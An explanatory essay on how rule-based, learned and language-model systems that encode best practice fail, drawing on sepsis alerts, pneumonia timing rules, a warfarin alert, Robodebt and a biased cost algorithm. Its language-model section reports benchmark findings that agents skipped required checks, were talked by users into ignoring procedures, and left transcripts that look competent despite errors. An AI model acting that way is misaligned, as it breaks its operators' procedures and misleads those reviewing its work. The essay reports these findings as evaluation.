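# How automated systems that encode best practice fail in use: automation bias, distribution shift and specification error

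## What these systems are and the three ways they fail

Many automated systems are built to carry out best practice, the procedure that experts or evidence recommend for a type of case. Hospital software warns of a dangerous infection according to clinical criteria, driving software follows traffic rules, and a benefits office's program applies the conditions for a payment. Such a system can do harm even when the practice is sound. Its builders may have written the objective down wrongly, which is specification error. It may meet cases unlike those it was built for, which is distribution shift. Or the overseer, the person meant to review and correct what the system does, may go along with its mistakes, a tendency called automation bias.

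Automated sepsis warnings show all three failures in one setting. Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by infection. It causes about 13 million deaths a year from about 49 million cases, according to the international treatment guideline, the *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026). Early treatment is critical, so the guideline recommends that hospitals screen acutely ill, high-risk patients and keep standard procedures for treating them. Guideline Central (2026) lists this among the guideline's strongest and best-supported recommendations. Computers now do much of the screening. *Evaluation of a Sepsis Alert System at a Veterans Affairs Medical Center* (Roberts, Akbar and colleagues, 2024) describes automated alerts as widely implemented, with mixed results.

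### Three ways to encode a practice

The oldest way to encode best practice is to write the rule by hand. A typical example is the St. John's alert, part of the hospital records software sold by Cerner. *Blood RNA biomarkers and a point-of-care elastase assay*, a study that used the alert to find its patients, gives the rule in full. The rule has five criteria: a temperature above 38.3°C or below 36°C, a heart rate above 95 beats a minute, at least 22 breaths a minute, a white cell count above 12,000 or below 4,000 per microlitre, and blood glucose between 141 and 200 mg/dl. Meeting three of them sets off the alert, or two if there is also evidence of organ failure, such as low blood pressure or raised lactate. A nurse could check by hand whether the software had applied the rule correctly.

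A learned model is built from past cases instead of such a list. Its designers decide what counts as the right answer in each case, and an algorithm finds the combination of readings that best reproduces those answers. The right answer may be an outcome, a diagnosis or what an expert did. *Hospital-Wide Sepsis Detection* trained models on the verdicts of a specialist sepsis unit, which had confirmed 11,864 cases among 218,715 hospital episodes. *Predicting sepsis treatment decisions in the paediatric emergency department using machine learning* (Gomes, Dhanoa and colleagues, 2025) trained models on a London hospital's records to predict which children the doctors would give antibiotics.

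The newest way is to give the written procedure to a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text, and tell it to carry the procedure out. A hospital might give the model its sepsis protocol and a patient's notes and ask for the next step. The hospital doesn't have to translate the protocol into thresholds or assemble labelled cases, but no code determines how the model will interpret an ambiguous sentence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models answered expert-level science questions yet struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows, which include protocols with many steps.

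Each form of system has a specification, which defines what counts as doing well. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) points out that the specification is often only implicit. In a large rule engine, software produces behaviour by recombining many facts and rules, and no one has written down the result for each situation. In a learned model, the specification lies in the choice of data set and training objective. For a language model, it is the text of the procedure together with how training has led the model to interpret such texts.

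### What the accuracy figures mean

Claims about these systems rest on a handful of measures, and the London model can supply the numbers for them. Gomes and colleagues set their triage model, which scores children on arrival, to catch about 73% of the true cases, because earlier evidence put doctors' own judgement near that level. A true case here means a child who received antibiotics, about 4% of the test group. Scaled to 1,000 children, their published rates give roughly this table:

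| | Received antibiotics | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 29 | 269 | 298 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 691 | 702 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the system flags (29 of 40, or about 73%). *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged (691 of 960, or 72%). Lowering the threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. The 2026 sepsis guideline favors sensitivity. According to NEJM Clinician's *Updated Surviving Sepsis Guidelines*, it favors screening by the SIRS criteria, the family that includes the St. John's rule, over qSOFA, a shorter score that misses more patients.

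*Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. Here it is 29 of 298, just under 10%, so about nine in ten flags a nurse answers will be false alarms. Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. Among the children who went on to blood tests, 38% of the test group received antibiotics. A second model reached a positive predictive value of 57% there, with the same sensitivity and a lower specificity of 65%.

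Two further measures assess the score behind the flag. *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The triage model reached 0.80. *Calibration* is how closely stated risks match observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, one in five of the patients it gives a 20% risk are true cases. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* stresses that a model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. For example, halving every score from a well-calibrated model leaves its AUROC unchanged, because the ranking is the same, but makes every stated risk half what it should be. The triage model tended to overstate risk. Researchers often leave calibration out, and the same article cites a review in which 56 of 71 studies did not report it.

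### Why people build them

The case for mechanical procedures is older than the computer. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) begins its account with the sociologist Ernest Burgess's 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. Burgess took 21 facts about each man that experts thought relevant, such as his age and previous offences, and counted how many were in his favour or against him. Three prison psychiatrists also judged the men's prospects. They did slightly better than the tally at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizable fraction of the cases undecided.

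About 20 such comparisons existed by 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the field in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Grove and Meehl count the statistical method as equal or better in every one, after correcting a study that Meehl had first scored for the clinicians. Meehl observed at the time that nearly all the studies predicted success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis, and he declined to generalise far (quoted in Pollock, *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*).

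A later and broader review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), pooled studies of health and human behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. Mechanical prediction was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In an earlier count of the 136 studies, Grove and Meehl found the formula more accurate in 64, the clinician more accurate in 8 and the two tied in 64, counting a gap such as 60% correct against 50% as a win. In most of the studies the clinicians had all the formula's information and more, and their years of experience made little or no difference. According to Kuncel (2013), people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it into a decision.

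Recent comparisons are more mixed than that record suggests. In *Machine-Learning Models Outperform Clinicians in Predicting Postnatal Growth Failure*, a model scored 79 out of 100 on very small newborns, while the median score for clinicians was 52. But in *Prognostic predictions in psychosis*, psychiatrists and a model did about equally badly at predicting who would be free of symptoms after psychosis, with AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.59. Therapists and a model also tied in *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, a study of self-injury, and the therapists' confidence had no detectable relation to their accuracy.

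For sepsis, by contrast, physicians outperformed the automated tools in one study. In *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis* (2024), 59 emergency physicians rated the likelihood of sepsis from 0 to 100, 15 minutes after each critically ill patient arrived. Over 2,484 encounters, their ratings had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.84 for a machine-learning model and about 0.67 for the standard rule-based scores. The study covers one hospital and measured accuracy against the discharge diagnosis, which the emergency physician's early opinion may have influenced. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that the average result across 136 studies holds in a particular ward.

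The rule-based figure also varies. *Hospital-Wide Sepsis Detection* reports 0.90 for its best rule and 0.95 for a learned model combined with a rule. However, the specialists in that study had confirmed cases using a version of the rule's own criteria, which favoured the rule.

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) gives a short mathematical explanation of why formulas do so well on average. Suppose that a share *q* of the patients with the same recorded data turn out to have sepsis, and that each prediction *p* is scored by a penalty *S*, which depends only on *p* and the outcome (1 for sepsis, 0 for none). The average penalty for the group is then *q* · *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) · *S*(*p*, 0). This expression contains nothing about the individual patient, so the best prediction depends only on *q* and the chosen penalty. If the penalty is the squared error,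 the best prediction is *q* itself. With a rate of 20%, a forecaster who says 20% for everyone has an average penalty of 0.16, and one who says 50% has 0.25. A clinician with the same data therefore cannot do better on average than a formula that has the rates right.

The proof holds only if someone chooses the penalty in advance, the possible outcomes are few, the data are machine-readable, and the rates among future patients resemble those among past ones. Meehl also knew that the data can lack a relevant fact. His example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. A person who knows about the leg will make a better prediction for that night than the table, and this is a large part of the reason for keeping an overseer.

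The evidence also covers only procedures whose output is precisely reproducible, because Grove and Meehl counted only those as mechanical. A language model that can answer the same case differently on two runs falls outside that definition, so its builders cannot cite the track record of formulas as evidence for it.

### Telling the three failures apart

A system has a specification error if it could satisfy its specification fully and still defeat the purpose behind it. When a patient comes to harm in a hospital with a sepsis alert, the test for this error is whether perfect obedience to the specification would have served the purpose. The London model, for example, predicts antibiotic treatment, so a flawless version would flag exactly the children whom doctors treat. If every doctor missed a child's sepsis, that child would count as a non-case and the alert would stay silent. Gomes and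 colleagues used antibiotics as a proxy, a measurable substitute for sepsis itself, because sepsis has no gold-standard test. But more data of the same kind would only make the model better at predicting what doctors do. Hand-written rules can fail in the same way. A patient on the way to sepsis who meets two of the St. John's criteria but shows no sign yet of organ failure sets off no alert, even though the software is working as specified.

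A system can also fail because it doesn't meet its specification on the cases it now gets, which is called distribution shift. The London model was trained on data from children who came to one emergency department in 2018 and 2019. At a hospital with different patients, the same readings may go with different rates of illness, which would make predictions that were right in London wrong there. Distribution shift that develops over time in a system already in use is called drift. Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades even though they lose their value within years.

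Answering this question requires checking whether the rates have changed. A single missed patient is not enough to show that, because the table above includes 11 missed children in every 1,000 even when the model performs exactly as reported.

These two failures are harder to tell apart in hand-written rules, because software applies a written threshold the same way on any ward. The St. John's alert treats a heart rate above 95 as a warning sign, while a paediatric alert described in *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* accepts anything from 90 to 180. On a children's ward, the adult rule will count healthy heart rates as warnings even though it is following its specification exactly. Investigators therefore have to ask whether following a rule perfectly would give the right result for the patients its authors had in mind, and also for the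 patients actually on the ward.

Engineers call these two checks verification and validation. Kroll and Berzins define verification as comparing a system's behaviour with its specification, and validation as comparing the specification with what people wanted. They add that both are hard to do when no one has written the specification down.

The remaining failure, automation bias, involves the nurse who saw the score. It is the tendency to follow a system's output over other available evidence, even when the output is wrong. In a commission error, the overseer acts on wrong output. For example, a nurse sees a high score and begins treatment for sepsis, although the patient is plainly recovering. In an omission error, the overseer misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a patient is confused and breathing fast, but nobody calls a doctor because no alert has appeared.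 In the table, the 269 false flags could lead to commission errors, and the 11 unflagged cases could lead to omission errors.

Before blaming the nurse, people should ask whether she had a real chance to catch the error. That takes evidence other than the score, time to look at it and the authority to act on it. Kroll and Berzins observe that human supervisors of automated systems are often ineffective, partly because of bias but also because of confusing interfaces, fatigue from too many alarms, and skills that fade without practice. A nurse who has had nine false alarms for every true one may well ignore the next alarm, which is the opposite of following the machine too readily.

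When the check happens also matters. In the Qatari hospital, the alert goes to the assigned nurse, who informs a physician, who reviews the records and can rule sepsis out. A false alarm therefore goes through two people before it affects the patient. But the process starts only when there is an alert, so a child whom the rule misses gets no review through it.

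## Turning written procedure into rules

Written guidelines leave gaps for their readers to fill. When the sepsis guideline recommends screening acutely ill, high-risk patients, a nurse will have a workable idea of who they are, but software needs a test that every patient either passes or fails. To write that test, someone has to define each term, set thresholds, list exceptions, decide which rule applies when two conflict, and specify what happens when data are missing. Each decision can lose something that the guideline left to the reader's judgement.

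Even a short rule contains several such decisions. The St. John's alert counts a heart rate of 96 as a warning sign but not one of 95. It counts blood glucose between 141 and 200 mg/dl, so a reading of 210 doesn't contribute to an alert. The upper limit may be meant to exclude people with diabetes, whose glucose is often high for other reasons. But if that reason isn't written beside the number, a programmer can't tell whether the limit is deliberate or a typing error.

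### Terms and thresholds: antibiotics within four hours

American hospitals learned how much a rule's terms and thresholds matter from one that doctors, not software, carried out. In 2003 the Infectious Diseases Society of America recommended that patients with pneumonia caught outside hospital receive antibiotics within four hours of hospitalization. The evidence was observational and the benefit small. Today's Hospitalist's *The case for faster treatment for community acquired pneumonia* describes a study of nearly 14,000 Medicare patients. Among those who had not received antibiotics before coming to hospital, 11.6% of those treated within four hours died within 30 days, compared with 12.7% of the others.

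Medicare and the body that accredits hospitals then turned the recommendation into a quality measure. They scored each hospital on how many of its pneumonia patients got antibiotics in time. According to NEJM Clinician, they counted anyone discharged with a pneumonia diagnosis, whether or not doctors had made it at admission. This definition is easy to apply to old records, but a doctor in an emergency department can't use it because the discharge diagnosis isn't known yet.

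Robert Wachter, a hospital physician writing for the Society of Hospital Medicine, explained how the measure changed doctors' behaviour. They had previously investigated an uncertain case until the diagnosis was clear, but now they had a strong incentive to give antibiotics within four hours, even if they were still unsure. A late dose counted against the hospital if the patient turned out to have pneumonia, but a needless dose for a patient who turned out to have heart failure didn't affect the score. The measure was a proxy for good pneumonia care, and a hospital could improve its score by treating people who didn't have pneumonia.

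Two before-and-after studies found less accurate diagnosis under the four-hour rule. Kanwar, Brar and colleagues (2007), in *Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics*, compared 518 patients admitted with a diagnosis of pneumonia in the first halves of 2003 and 2005. The share who received antibiotics within four hours rose from 53.8% to 65.8%, while the share whose final diagnosis was pneumonia fell from 75.9% to 58.9%. The number of unconfirmed cases rose from about 48 to about 131. Mortality did not change significantly.

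Welker, Huston and McCue (2008), in *Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia*, studied 548 patients before and after the target for giving the first antibiotic dose dropped from eight hours to four. The odds that a patient met set criteria for pneumonia at admission were 39% lower under the four-hour target. The average time to the first dose was already well under four hours and fell only from 167 minutes to 158, so the new target put pressure on doctors without making treatment much faster.

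A national study, *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (2009), found no such effect. It analysed 13,042 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms between 2001 and 2005. Doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 10% of visits before hospitals' scores became public and 11% afterwards, and gave antibiotics in 34% of visits before and 35% afterwards. The survey data did not show whether each diagnosis was correct, so accuracy could have fallen unnoticed, but only if the increase in false diagnoses was offset by a similar increase in missed cases. The study also had no data on which hospitals had a financial stake in their scores. The local studies are good evidence that the rule could distort diagnosis, but the national study is a reason to doubt that it did so everywhere.

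According to *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia*, the rule's owners changed it anyway, moving the limit from four hours to six and leaving cases of "diagnostic uncertainty" out of the score. The Infectious Diseases Society dropped the time limit and recommended only that patients get the first dose in the emergency department. Leaving out uncertain cases repairs the definition, because it brings the measured patients closer to those in the original studies, who were known to have pneumonia. Moving the limit only gives hospitals more time. Wachter thought that six hours would do less harm than four but was no better supported by evidence.

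### Exceptions: a drug alert that was hard to override

Written guidelines allow for exceptions with words such as "usually" and "unless indicated". A program has to list each exception, and it may block people whose exception isn't listed. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania measured the consequences in a randomized trial published in 2010, which Strom and Schinnar (2011) summarise in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*.

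The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. The hospital's pharmacists already phoned any clinician who prescribed the two together, but some clinicians kept prescribing both. The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 resident doctors and nurse practitioners either to that standard practice or to a pop-up alert that blocked the order. Clinicians could get past the alert by calling the pharmacy or by entering the one reason it accepted, which was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia.

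The alert changed prescribing a great deal. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 control-group orders that would have set off an alert. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined.

The alert also delayed treatment that patients needed. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient was not given it to prevent infection. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three. In all, the researchers linked the alert to a delay or omission in four of the 52 patients it involved. None of the four patients' records showed an infection or a clot that the delay could have caused. But the hospital's ethics board, which had first questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from the control group, judged the risk serious enough to stop the trial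 early.

The wording of the alert accounts for some of the risk. It prohibited the combination except where the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. A clinician trying to start warfarin was told to stop the antibiotic, after which the order would go through. The alert had no written exception for a patient who urgently needed warfarin, or who needed both drugs under close monitoring. The phone call to the pharmacy was meant to cover any exceptions the alert didn't list, but it didn't always work.

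The trial could not show whether the alert did more good than harm, because it measured prescriptions rather than bleeds. Strom and Schinnar note that someone would have to review the records of patients who received both drugs to find out how many were harmed.

### Conflicts: one patient and five guidelines

A rule that is right for one disease can be wrong for a patient who has several. In *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients With Multiple Comorbid Diseases*, Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005) examined what happens when a doctor follows every relevant guideline at once. They invented a 79-year-old woman with five diseases of moderate severity: osteoporosis, osteoarthritis, type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lung condition). They then assembled a treatment plan from the guidelines, choosing the simplest and cheapest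 option wherever they had a choice.

The resulting plan had 12 medications, taken in 19 doses a day at five different times, and 14 non-drug activities. The medications alone cost $406 a month. Some of the drugs could interact with each other, or worsen one disease while treating another. The advice on exercise was also contradictory. The woman was supposed to do weight-bearing exercise for osteoporosis, but the diabetes guideline included a caution that she might need to avoid it if diabetes had damaged the nerves in her feet.

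Such patients are not unusual. Boyd and colleagues reported that half of Americans over 65 have three or more chronic diseases. Yet only four of the nine guidelines they reviewed addressed older people with several conditions, and none discussed the total burden of treatment on the patient. The study is limited as evidence of harm because the woman was hypothetical and the guidelines date from 2005 or earlier. A good doctor would also not have followed all of them exactly. But software built from the same guidelines would apply every rule whose conditions were met, unless its builders had specified which rules override others.

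Builders usually resolve conflicts with a priority order. They may let a warning override a recommendation, or a specific rule override a general one. The first policy would favour the diabetes guideline on exercise, and the woman would lose the benefit to her bones. That might be right for someone with advanced nerve damage but wrong for someone with a slight loss of feeling. The committees behind the separate guidelines had not supplied a priority order, so someone else has to.

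Guideline authors also could not have written advice for every combination of diseases. Five diseases can combine in 26 ways if a patient has at least two of them. The nine diseases in the review give 502 combinations, even without accounting for severity. Guideline authors can realistically cover the common pairs, since nine diseases form only 36 pairs. For the rest, the system needs to detect when its rules conflict and pass the case to someone who can weigh them.

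### Missing data: Robodebt

Software also has to handle missing facts. Suppose a patient has a fever and a fast heart rate, but the white cell count is not back from the laboratory. Under the St. John's rule, two criteria without organ failure are not enough for an alert. If the software treats the missing count as normal, it sends no alert. If it treats the count as abnormal, many healthy people will set off alerts. It could also mark the result as unknown and show the nurse that one more criterion would complete the rule, but a builder has to think of that in advance.

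The Australian government's Robodebt scheme produced false debts on a large scale through its rule for filling in missing facts. The scheme looked for people who had been overpaid benefits by comparing the earnings they had reported with the figures employers gave the tax office. When the two differed, the person had to go online and explain. Self-Employed Australia, a lobby group that reprints part of the official inquiry's report, says the program averaged the employer's figure if the person did not respond, did not explain the difference or agreed with the figure. It divided the figure evenly over the fortnights in question and used the result as the person's income in each.

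Benefits, however, depended on what someone earned in each fortnight. A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 in total, then lose her job and spend the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Averaging her earnings over all 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, the first A$100 of earnings doesn't affect it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. These are round figures, not the actual Australian rates.

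| Per fortnight | While working | While on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | not claimed | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | none | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment reaches A$5,850, though she owes nothing. The arithmetic is correct, but the error is using an annual total to answer a question about particular fortnights.

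Her debt also depends on the dates her employer entered. According to the reprinted report, the program often averaged income over the employment period the employer had given. The false debt would appear if the employer had entered the whole year, but not if it had entered her real dates, because all the income would then have fallen in the fortnights when she was working.

Averaging can go wrong even for someone who is on benefit all year. With the same illustrative figures, the benefit for a fortnight with earnings *y* is

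*b*(*y*) = max(0, 500 − 0.5 · max(0, *y* − 100)).

A casual worker who earns A$2,000 in one fortnight and nothing in the next is due 0 + 500 = A$500 over the two. Averaging the earnings to A$1,000 a fortnight gives 50 + 50 = A$100, which creates a false debt of A$400. With smaller sums, the error can run the other way. Someone who earns A$200 and then nothing is due 450 + 500 = A$950, but averaging gives A$1,000 and misses an overpayment of A$50. Averaging is always right for people whose earnings never change, so a tester who tried the program only on people with steady jobs would have found nothing wrong.

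Many people on benefits don't have steady jobs. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme for the inquiry, wrote in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially unlikely to have stable earnings, because the academic and tax years don't coincide. When he noticed the problem in 2017, he thought "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

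The department's handling of people who did not reply made the faulty calculation worse. It applied the same calculation to a person who never saw the request as to one who agreed with the employer's figure. When a fact was missing, the department made an assumption that favoured its own claim, and the recipient had to find the evidence to rebut it.

The Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government did not stop raising debts solely on averaged income until November 2019, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the official inquiry. In 2020 the government settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024) says the commission found that the scheme's results were inaccurate and that it calculated people's income in a way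 the Social Security Act did not allow. The program used a different definition of income from the one already set out in law.

### Giving the prose to a language model

A builder can give the written procedure to a language model instead of translating it into code. The model then has to make the decisions that translating it would have required, and make them while handling a case. These include what "urgent" means, whether an exception three pages back applies and what to do about a missing date. Two benchmarks from 2025 tested how reliably models do this as agents, meaning systems that act by calling software tools.

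*SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covered seven areas of customer service with 167 tools and more than 900 test cases. The researchers wrote each standard operating procedure both as a program and as prose. They gave the agent the prose, then used the program to check whether it had carried out the required steps and refused requests that broke the conditions. A bank's agent, for example, might have to verify a customer's identity before looking at the balance. Of the 18 models tested, the best reasoning models did well, but other strong models passed only 30% to 50% of the cases. Users could also talk agents into ignoring the procedure.

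Nandi and colleagues (2025) at Amazon built the similarly named *SOP-Bench* from more than 1,800 tasks in ten industrial areas. They generated long procedures resembling those that companies use, and had people validate the test cases. Agents that only called tools completed 27% of the tasks on average, compared with 48% for agents that alternated between written reasoning and tool calls, so the software around the model made a considerable difference. When the researchers offered many more tools than a task required, the agents called the wrong ones nearly every time.

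Newer models have replaced those in both studies, so the scores are weak evidence of how often an agent would fail in late 2026. The kinds of error are still worth testing for. An agent may skip a check, give in to a persistent user or pick a plausible but wrong tool, and each error can leave a transcript that reads like competent work.

Both benchmarks also measure whether an agent follows a procedure whose correct result is already known. An agent could score 100% and still create the woman's debt if its instructions were to average her income. Such tests also don't show what an agent will do when the procedure doesn't cover a case, such as the patient who urgently needs warfarin. A program with no rule for that patient will block the order every time, so people may notice the pattern, but a language model may improvise a sensible answer in one case and a harmful one in the next.

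### Remedies, and the case against discretion

Rule writers can expose much of this trouble before anyone runs the system by stating whom the rules cover. A statement of scope for the pneumonia measure would have shown that the evidence came from patients with a known diagnosis, and a reader could then have asked what doctors should do about everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends something similar for the benefits agency. Where the agency intends to exclude a group of people from a compliance process, it should document the criteria, and the technical specification should normally include the mechanism that excludes them. If the program has no field for an exclusion, it can't apply it, even when a policy document promises it.

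Recording the reason for each rule makes later changes safer. The glucose limit in a sepsis alert, for example, might have one line beside it naming the patients it is meant to exclude and the study that supports it. The commission also recommends making business rules and algorithms available for independent expert scrutiny. The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* reports that the government accepted 56 recommendations, at least in principle. Acceptance doesn't show that the recommendations work, and none of the cases here includes a controlled test of written scope or recorded reasons. The argument for both practices is that they take little effort and would have put the faulty assumption where someone could read it.

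Test cases can do more if they cover the rule's edge cases. For an income rule, the builders should include someone who worked half the year, someone with irregular shifts and someone who doesn't reply. A drug alert should be tested on a patient for whom either drug is urgent, and a set of disease rules on patients with each common pair of conditions. The expected answers must come from people who know the practice. If the programmers take them from the specification, tests of the income rule will confirm only that the software averages income as specified. Wachter complained that the pneumonia measure went into use without field-testing or input from emergency doctors, and the Royal Commission called for genuine consultation with frontline staff.

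No list of test cases will be complete, which is the argument for letting people override a rule if they state a reason. The stated reasons leave a record of how the override is used. In the Pennsylvania trial, clinicians used the on-screen exception for only seven alerts, so there was little sign of people abusing it to escape the block. If reviewers see the same reason recurring and find it sound, the builders can add it to the rule as a written exception.

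One objection to discretion is that it brings back the inconsistency that mechanical rules were meant to remove. Two patients with the same readings may get different treatment because different doctors are on duty. The long record of comparisons between clinicians and formulas supports this objection and counts against any override based on a general feeling that a case is different. In the Pennsylvania control group, clinicians kept their discretion and reordered the drug in more than 86% of cases despite the pharmacists' calls. Some of those patients may have needed both drugs, but the trial didn't establish how many.

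The objection is weaker against an override that depends on a specific fact missing from the data, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. A colleague can check a reason such as "the patient needs warfarin today because of a new clot", but not one such as "clinical judgement". Requiring a checkable reason preserves most of the rule's consistency and allows for cases its writers did not foresee. It also takes time, and busy staff may learn to type whatever lets the order through.

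How hard it should be to override a block depends on how much harm a mistaken block would do. Strom concluded, according to HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good*, that hospitals should use hard stops extremely judiciously, where there is no alternative. His example was an order to give a pregnant woman isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects. A mistaken block there delays acne treatment, while one on warfarin can leave a patient at risk of a clot.

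## Choosing what a learned system predicts or maximises

A close reader of the Robodebt rules could have found the step that averaged a year's income, but a learned system has no such step. Its objective comes from a label, which is the item in each past record that its designers treat as the right answer, or from a reward, which is a score the system receives for what it does.

When a system is trained on labels, an algorithm predicts the label for each past case, measures the error, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it. When a system is trained on a reward, it tries an action, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Training does nothing to protect whatever the label or reward leaves out.

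Designers rarely have a record of what they care about, so they use a proxy, as the London team did with antibiotic treatment. A proxy that correlates closely with the real target in past data can stop doing so once people act on the predictions or the system searches for higher scores.

### Cost of care in place of need for care

Many American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. The help is expensive, so they use commercial algorithms to choose who gets it. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a typical one, which used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year.

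The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It asked doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia in Black patients than in White patients with the same scores.

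The algorithm was good at its specified task, which was to predict cost. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 over the next year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, discrimination and low trust in doctors keep Black patients from getting care they need. Black patients therefore tended to get lower scores than equally sick White patients, and a perfect predictor of cost would also have scored them lower. This was a specification error, and comparing predicted with actual costs could not have exposed it.

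To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation removed the gap entirely, which no available label did. To test how much a better label would help, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above its 97th percentile.

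| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The models differed much less in the other columns, so a builder who compared them only on predictive performance would have had little warning of how much the choice of label mattered.

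Doctors' review did little to correct the error. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores, at the hospital's actual enrolment rates, would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9%.

### One sepsis model and three definitions of sepsis

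The designers of the cost algorithm chose a convenient label over a medical one. Designers who choose a medical label still have to choose a definition, because official definitions of the same disease can differ. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested one model against three official definitions of sepsis.

The model was the second version of a sepsis predictor from Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software. The first version had done poorly in independent evaluations. Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States, trained the second version on about 250,000 of its own patient encounters. The researchers then ran a silent trial on 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024. The model scored live cases every 15 minutes, but staff could not see the scores.

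The training label was Sepsis-3, a definition common in research. American hospitals report care quality under a different definition, SEP-1, which combines the older SIRS criteria with signs of organ dysfunction. The Adult Sepsis Event, or ASE, is a public health definition based on blood cultures, sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction. The positive predictive values and warning times below are for thresholds that balance sensitivity against specificity.

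| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| ASE | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, a definition it was not trained on. One likely reason is that SEP-1 depends on abnormal vital signs and test results, which are among the model's inputs. But its flags were correct more often under Sepsis-3, because more than twice as many patients met that definition. A supplier could truthfully report an AUROC of 0.94 or 0.85 for the same model on the same patients, depending on the definition used.

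The definitions also classify individual patients differently. Sepsis-3 covered 5,832 encounters and SEP-1 covered 2,366, so at least 3,466 counted as sepsis under Sepsis-3 but not under SEP-1. Before looking at any accuracy figure, a hospital therefore has to decide which patients nurses should be alerted about. If it wants to treat infections early, a definition designed for counting cases afterwards may be a poor guide.

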